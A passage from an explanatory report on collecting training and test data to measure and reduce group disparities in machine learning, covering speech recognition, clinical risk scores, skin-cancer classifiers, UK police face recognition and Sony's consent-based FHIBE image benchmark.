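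Developers often have to add data from other sources. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this approach with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its patients, added 1,000 from another hospital, and checked whether accuracy improved for the ethnic groups whose share had grown. They found no statistically significant link between a group's change in share and its change in accuracy. Adding patients from only the group they wanted to help did not reliably improve accuracy for that group either.

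These tests were too small to rule out a real benefit. Each test set had 400 patients, and at one hospital only about 1.5% of patients were Black, so its test set would have included about six Black patients. In a group of six, one changed prediction moves accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

Accuracy was more closely related to whether the model predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred in the group. If a model predicts death for 30% of a group and 10% die, at least 20% of its predictions must be wrong. The link is partly arithmetic, but it does show a danger in borrowing data from other hospitals. Adding patients from a hospital that admits much sicker people can make a model predict death too often, even if those patients belong to the right ethnic group.

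### Where group data helps greatly

The clearest benefits are in speech recognition. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. They measured its word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words.

| Hours of Kinyarwanda added | Word error rate |
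|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% |
| 1 | 47.6% |
| 50 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 9.8% |
| About 1,400 | 7.1% |

One hour of training data did not help, 50 hours removed almost three quarters of the errors, and going from 50 to 200 hours lowered the error rate by fewer than three more percentage points. The test recordings had little background noise or variety of speakers, so the error rate on real phone calls would probably be higher.

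The benefit also seems to depend on how badly a model serves people to begin with. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), who work for the company Eloky, trained a public recogniser on about 950 hours of speech from people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. For 41 new speakers, this halved the share of characters it got wrong, from 12.2% to 6.1%. They also grouped 124 new speakers by how accurately a different recogniser transcribed their speech. On sentences that were not in the training data, the extra training removed 20% of the errors for the group transcribed most accurately and 41% for the group transcribed least accurately. After the extra training, the recogniser still got 31% of characters wrong for the latter group.

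*Mići Princ* (2026) gives a smaller example from Chakavian, a dialect spoken in Croatia. Further training reduced a speech recognition model's word errors by 63% for two speakers in the training data and by 40% to 45% for two who were not.

The most likely reason the speech results differ from the income and X-ray results is that models vary in how much they can learn about a group from other people's data. A recogniser can't learn Kinyarwanda words from English ones, but a model can learn from men's records that education and long hours go with higher pay, which is also true of women. Alloula and colleagues' account of representations would predict this difference, though they did not test it on speech. The experiments also differ in design. The speech researchers added group data to what the model already had, while Alloula and colleagues took data away from one group whenever they gave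 more to another. Tan and colleagues added patients from hospitals whose records could differ in many other ways. The city's callers speak English with an accent, so the city should probably expect a smaller benefit than a new language would bring, but a larger one than in the income data.

### When the labels are wrong

Extra data does little to correct label bias. In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Similar tools scored about 200 million people a year. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the software predicted what each patient would cost.

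Cost is a poor proxy for need when people have unequal access to care. As *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, White patients are more likely to seek treatment, so their care costs more than that of equally sick patients from racial minorities. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the risk score that led to automatic enrolment for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

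The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed a problem. Adding data from more Black patients would have given it more information about what hospitals spend on them, but the gap between spending and need would have remained.

Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels do the most harm when a model can infer group membership from other features. In the income data, the other columns strongly predicted who was a woman, and flipping all of the women's positive labels widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.55. In the employment data, where the other columns predicted race much less well, the same treatment widened the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09. This increase was smaller partly because the model also became worse at finding positive cases in the advantaged group.

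### Rebalancing and synthetic data

A developer who can't collect more data can weight or repeat a small group's existing records to give them more influence in training, but this adds no new information. Rolf and colleagues found that weighting records to match the population made little difference on two of their five datasets and made predictions of book ratings worse. For images, they got better results by training the model to minimise error for the group with the highest error. Both methods helped most when a group had a tiny share of the data, and neither helped as much as starting with a good mix of groups.

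Collecting the same amount of new data from each group is not always best. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method that uses a small sample to estimate how hard each group's records are to learn, then recommends either collecting evenly or concentrating on one group. On chest X-rays, following its recommendations narrowed the gap in performance between Black and White patients for all nine findings, by 29% to 96.5%. But for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the model performed worse for both groups. Its score fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients. Developers should therefore check each group's results as well as the gap.

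Synthetic data, which a generative model makes by imitating real records, can enlarge a group in a dataset without collecting more real records. Tan and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found it worked better than resampling real records when each record had many features. Gulamali and colleagues caution that it does not necessarily replace good real data, because large models can break down when they train on the output of earlier models. A generator trained on only 40 Vietnamese speakers can produce thousands of variations on their voices, but it has no information about how other Vietnamese speakers sound, and it may reproduce any errors in the original labels.

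### Check the labels, run a pilot, then collect

The city should check the labels first because this is cheap and a pilot with biased labels would mislead. It could pick 200 recordings at random from each language group and have people who know the accent transcribe them again without seeing the original transcripts. If the two versions disagree much more often for Vietnamese speakers, the city should correct the transcripts before buying more. In a test on Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, Akera and colleagues found signs of unclear or faulty reference transcripts in 38.6% of the worst-scoring recordings, though their automatic check also flagged some that were merely short.

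When the label is a proxy, the developer should compare it with a more direct measure. Gulamali and colleagues applied AEquity to the health-cost case using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Among high-risk patients, they found a clear difference between Black and White patients when the label was cost, but no significant difference when it was the number of chronic conditions. A developer could have found the problem with the cost label before collecting the other 97% of the data.

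In the pilot, the developer trains the model with several shares of data from the group, such as 0%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and repeats each with different random draws. The pilot should start from the model the developer plans to release, because the value of the group's data depends on what that model has already learned. Varying the total amount of data as well helps separate the benefit of the group's data from the benefit of more data in general. If data from the group is very scarce, Ceccon and colleagues recommend using it for testing before training.

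A pilot is a poor guide to the best mix of groups for a much larger dataset. Rolf and colleagues ran a pilot with 5,000 book reviews from two genres, then used their formula to choose the mix that would minimise error for whichever genre had the higher error. Over ten repeats, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0 to 4% for a new dataset of the same size, and from almost 0 to 82% for one eight times as large.

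Buying data in stages is therefore safer. Suppose the city's pilot finds word error rates for Vietnamese speakers of 30%, 22% and 17% with 250, 500 and 1,000 of their recordings. The first doubling cut the error by 8 points and the second by 5. If each further doubling cuts it by five-eighths as much as the one before, as the formula implies, 2,000 recordings would cut it by about 3 more points, and 4,000 by about 2 more after that. The city could buy the first extra thousand, measure again, then decide whether 2 points are worth the price of another 2,000. If the error had stayed at 30% throughout the pilot, the city would do better to look for another cause, such as poor phone lines, than to buy more recordings of the same kind.

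## Collecting test data that shows how each group fares

The error rates in the city's pilot are only as reliable as its test recordings. A model may learn to transcribe Vietnamese speakers partly from other people's calls, but even a thousand accurate transcripts of those calls do not show how many mistakes it makes with Vietnamese speakers. A group may therefore need few training examples and still need several hundred people in the test set.

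### How many people to test

Suppose the city counts a transcript as correct if it gets the caller's address right. The number of people it needs from each group is

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

Here a is the accuracy the city expects, m is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Measuring an accuracy of 90% to within 3 points requires about 385 people (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009).

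If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample needs 19,250 people to include 385 of its members. Getting a separate figure for a quarter of that group, such as its oldest members, takes a sample of 77,000. A test set of 1,000 holds only about 20 members of the group, which gives a margin of error of roughly 13 points for them. The set can still look large enough because the margin for everyone together is about 2 points. A model that was right for just 75% of the group would still score 90% or better on 20 of its members about one time in eleven.

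Oversampling requires far fewer callers. The city could test 385 from each of its four language groups, 1,540 in all, whereas a proportional sample would need 7,700 callers to include 385 Vietnamese speakers. After oversampling, the city has to reweight the results by each group's share of callers before it quotes an overall figure. If a model is right for 95% of a group that makes up 98% of callers and 75% of a group that makes up the other 2%, its reweighted accuracy is 94.6%. Its unweighted accuracy, on a test set with equal numbers from each group, is 85%. Readers can't see the 75% in either figure, so the city should publish each group's accuracy too.

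### Testing on different patients

The skin-cancer study shows that group results can be hard to interpret when the test set is small. HAM10000 does not record skin type, so Morales-Forero and colleagues needed other images to test the five models they had trained on it. They analysed 165 images from Bogotá, 107 of lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and 58 of darker skin (types IV to VI). Each model classified the lesions as malignant or benign.

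| Model | Cancers found: lighter / darker skin | Benign lesions cleared: lighter / darker | "Malignant" calls that were right: lighter / darker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89% / 79% | 71% / 59% | 90% / 48% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95% / 89% | 39% / 38% | 82% / 41% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90% / 95% | 50% / 31% | 84% / 40% |
| EfficientNet-V2-B0 | 85% / 74% | 39% / 31% | 80% / 34% |
| VGG-16 | 97% / 95% | 11% / 0% | 75% / 32% |

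The widest gap is in the last column, precision. Low precision means more false alarms, but the paper's introduction incorrectly describes it as models classifying cancers as benign. Missed cancers affect the first column, where the gaps are smaller and MobileNet-V2 did better on darker skin.

Precision also depends on how common cancer is among the images. The paper's figures imply that 74% of the lighter-skin images were malignant, compared with 33% of the darker-skin ones. If only 33% of the lighter-skin images had been malignant, the same ResNet-50 model would have had a precision of about 60% on them instead of 90%. So most of ResNet-50's gap in precision comes from the mix of cases. The rest may reflect a real difference in performance, since all five models also correctly identified a smaller share of benign lesions on darker skin, though for DenseNet-121 the difference was tiny.

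The darker-skin images included only 19 cancers, so the margin of error on the share of them that ResNet-50 found is about 18 percentage points. To measure how often a model misses cancer in a group, a developer needs several hundred members of that group who have cancer, plus several hundred who don't if the developer also wants to measure false alarms.

### Face recognition in British policing

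When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, using software from Cognitec. Trained operators check the results, which officers are supposed to treat as leads, not evidence.

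*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, describes a test of facial recognition software on 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory searched for each volunteer among about 180,000 custody photographs. When the collection included a photograph of the volunteer, the software ranked it first in 99.9% of searches.

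The failure appeared when the laboratory took the volunteer's photograph out, so that any match had to be wrong, and separated the results by group. The software gives each match a similarity score, and police can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. With the threshold at 0.8, the results were:

| Group | Volunteers | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% |
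| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% |
| All volunteers, including other ethnicities | 401 | 2.7% |

The average for Black volunteers, 5.5%, would have understated the problem for women and overstated it for men. A test set that matched the people police arrest would probably have missed the problem among Black women. They account for about 1% of arrests in the figures the laboratory cites, so 401 volunteers chosen in that proportion would have included about four Black women. Reweighting the rates to match those arrests lowers the overall rate from 2.7% to about 0.6%.

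A false match puts someone whose photograph is in the database at risk, since an officer may take them for the suspect. The wrongly matched person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search picture. A higher threshold reduces this risk but misses more real matches. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches, but it found the right person in only 92% of searches, ranging from 98% for Asian volunteers to 87% for Black volunteers.

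Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs first learned of the bias in September 2024. Their national council raised the threshold, then reversed this the following month after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council and the Home Office would not tell the reporters which threshold police now use. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

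The Home Office published the laboratory's findings in December 2025. It said it had bought new software that can run without significant differences between groups, and it asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before. In November 2026 the inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators hadn't known that the results were not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog that month in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using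 facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Reporting the results

The police test shows why it matters to count people as well as pictures. The laboratory ran about ten searches per volunteer, or roughly 590 for the 60 Black women. Its standard error for their false-match rate is 2.6 percentage points, about twice what 590 unrelated searches would give, so the searches provided only about as much information as 130 independent ones. The true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. Wilding and Boffey state that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women, but that ratio is much less certain because the rate for white women probably comes from a single false match.

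Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, found this kind of problem to be widespread in software that analyses video of operations. They consulted 92 experts over several rounds to list common mistakes, then looked for those mistakes in published papers. Frames from one operation resemble each other, so treating them as independent made results look more certain than they were and could change which algorithm ranked first. Averages also hid failures. One program that outlines surgical instruments had a reasonable average score over a whole operation but did much worse in the operation's two most important phases.

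A developer should report how many people from each group took part and how many images or recordings they supplied, with a margin of error that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person. It should report false alarms and missed cases separately, at the threshold users will set, and name the software version. British police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was already out. Cognitec said in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias, but police can't assume so without repeating the test.

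Good results on old records may not carry over to ordinary use either. Reinke and colleagues cite programs designed to help doctors spot bowel polyps. These improved detection in earlier tests, but in a randomised trial in community practice they did not help doctors find more of the growths that can turn into cancer.

### Asking people for their pictures

A developer who needs test data from several hundred people in each group has to find those people and ask them for it. The most thoroughly documented attempt for photographs is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony's AI research division released in 2025 for testing software that finds, outlines or compares faces and bodies. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark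 was made.

Sony hired outside companies to recruit adults online. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants had to answer two of three English questions correctly and could not live in mainland China, countries under US sanctions, or the states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. The datasheet gives no reason for excluding the four states, though Illinois, Texas and Washington all have laws specifically about biometric data. Sony also told the companies not to reward participants for recruiting others, in case people felt pressured to join.

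Every subject in the images signed a consent form, and Sony used an image generator to paint over bystanders. Recruiters had to warn participants that strangers might misuse the public images, for instance to make deepfakes. Participants received at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to those who supplied images was 12 times that minimum.

Participants in Sony's FHIBE dataset described their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph. Sony also asked about disability and pregnancy, but it publishes only totals for these to protect participants. Outside researchers therefore cannot use FHIBE to check whether software works worse for disabled people.

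A participant can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony promises to handle requests within 30 days, release a new version without the person's images, and email everyone who downloaded the old version to ask them to delete it. Sony cannot undo research or software that others have already produced with the images.

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and roughly $450,000 for checking, legal work and a data platform, or about $74 for each image it released. That excludes the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project. Problems with consent or copyright forms alone led Sony to reject 5,855 images.

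Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test widely used models on eight tasks. The models tended to do worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry, but the pattern varied from model to model. Detailed labels sometimes pointed to a cause. For example, three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", largely because their hairstyles varied more. A developer could therefore try making the model less sensitive to hair before collecting more images of women.

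The labels also helped explain why two datasets gave opposite results. Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on FACET, an older dataset. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at FHIBE pictures in which most of the body was visible, the difference was no longer statistically significant for one detector. The poses and settings in a test set can therefore make a detector appear to work better for one group than another.

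FHIBE still has large gaps. Sony wanted roughly equal numbers across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people. About 45% of the images come from Africa, only 4.4% from Europe, and 0.3% from the poorest countries. Dividing people by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. Even if every image showed a different person, a score based on nine would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The images are also tidier than those on the web, with people near the centre of the frame, and many models scored better on them.

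The recruiting companies paid more for people from groups that were hard to find, which gave others a reason to pose as members using someone else's photographs. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images, which were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin, so the removal probably made the shortage of older people worse. Sony then closely checked 400 of the remaining participants and found pictures of 14 of them online, so about 3.5% of the rest may be suspect too.

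### When being counted is a risk

Some people have good reason to stay out of a dataset. Police may use a face recogniser against them, and companies may profit from their pictures without paying them. Xiang and colleagues note that collecting more data from a marginalised group can add to its "hypervisibility", the unusual amount of scrutiny it already gets.

Datasets meant to make AI fairer can still use photographs of people without their consent. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million labelled photographs meant to help researchers make face recognition work equally well for everyone. The photographs came from Flickr, under licences that permit reuse, but NBC News reported that March that the people in them had not given consent. Photographers grant these licences, and Xiang and colleagues warn that many developers wrongly assume the licences also resolve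 privacy concerns.

The British police test has a similar weakness. Its 401 volunteers gave informed consent, but the laboratory does not mention consent from the roughly 116,000 people whose custody photographs made up the rest of the collection. The inspectors later found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

Individual consent may also not be enough when data describes a whole people. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and practitioners, published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should gain from data about them and have a say in who collects it, who sees it and what it is used for. The alliance wrote them in response to the open-data movement, which promotes making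 data easy to find and reuse but pays little attention to who holds power over it.

The Pima diabetes data would do badly by this standard, since programmers have practised on it for decades without any clear gain for the community. FHIBE would meet it only in part, because each participant can withdraw but a community has no joint say over images of its members. By contrast, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered recordings of Māori speech from volunteers, built its own speech recogniser, and declined to give the recordings to large technology companies.

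Defenders of inclusion reply that a system can still be used on people who stay out of its test data. British police ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, whether or not anyone had measured the errors for Black women. Xiang and colleagues add that developers who lack properly collected test data may not check for bias.

This is a good argument for testing with people who consent, and a few hundred from each group can be enough, but it doesn't justify using a million photographs without permission. The argument also depends on someone acting on the results, and the police chiefs went back to the lower threshold even though they knew about the bias.

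The reply is weakest when people object to the system itself. If a government uses face recognition to track members of a minority, correcting the software's errors on their faces makes them easier to track. Sony prohibits using FHIBE to evaluate law-enforcement tools. The ban keeps participants from unwillingly helping to improve police surveillance, but it also stops anyone from using their pictures to find out whose faces police software misidentifies.
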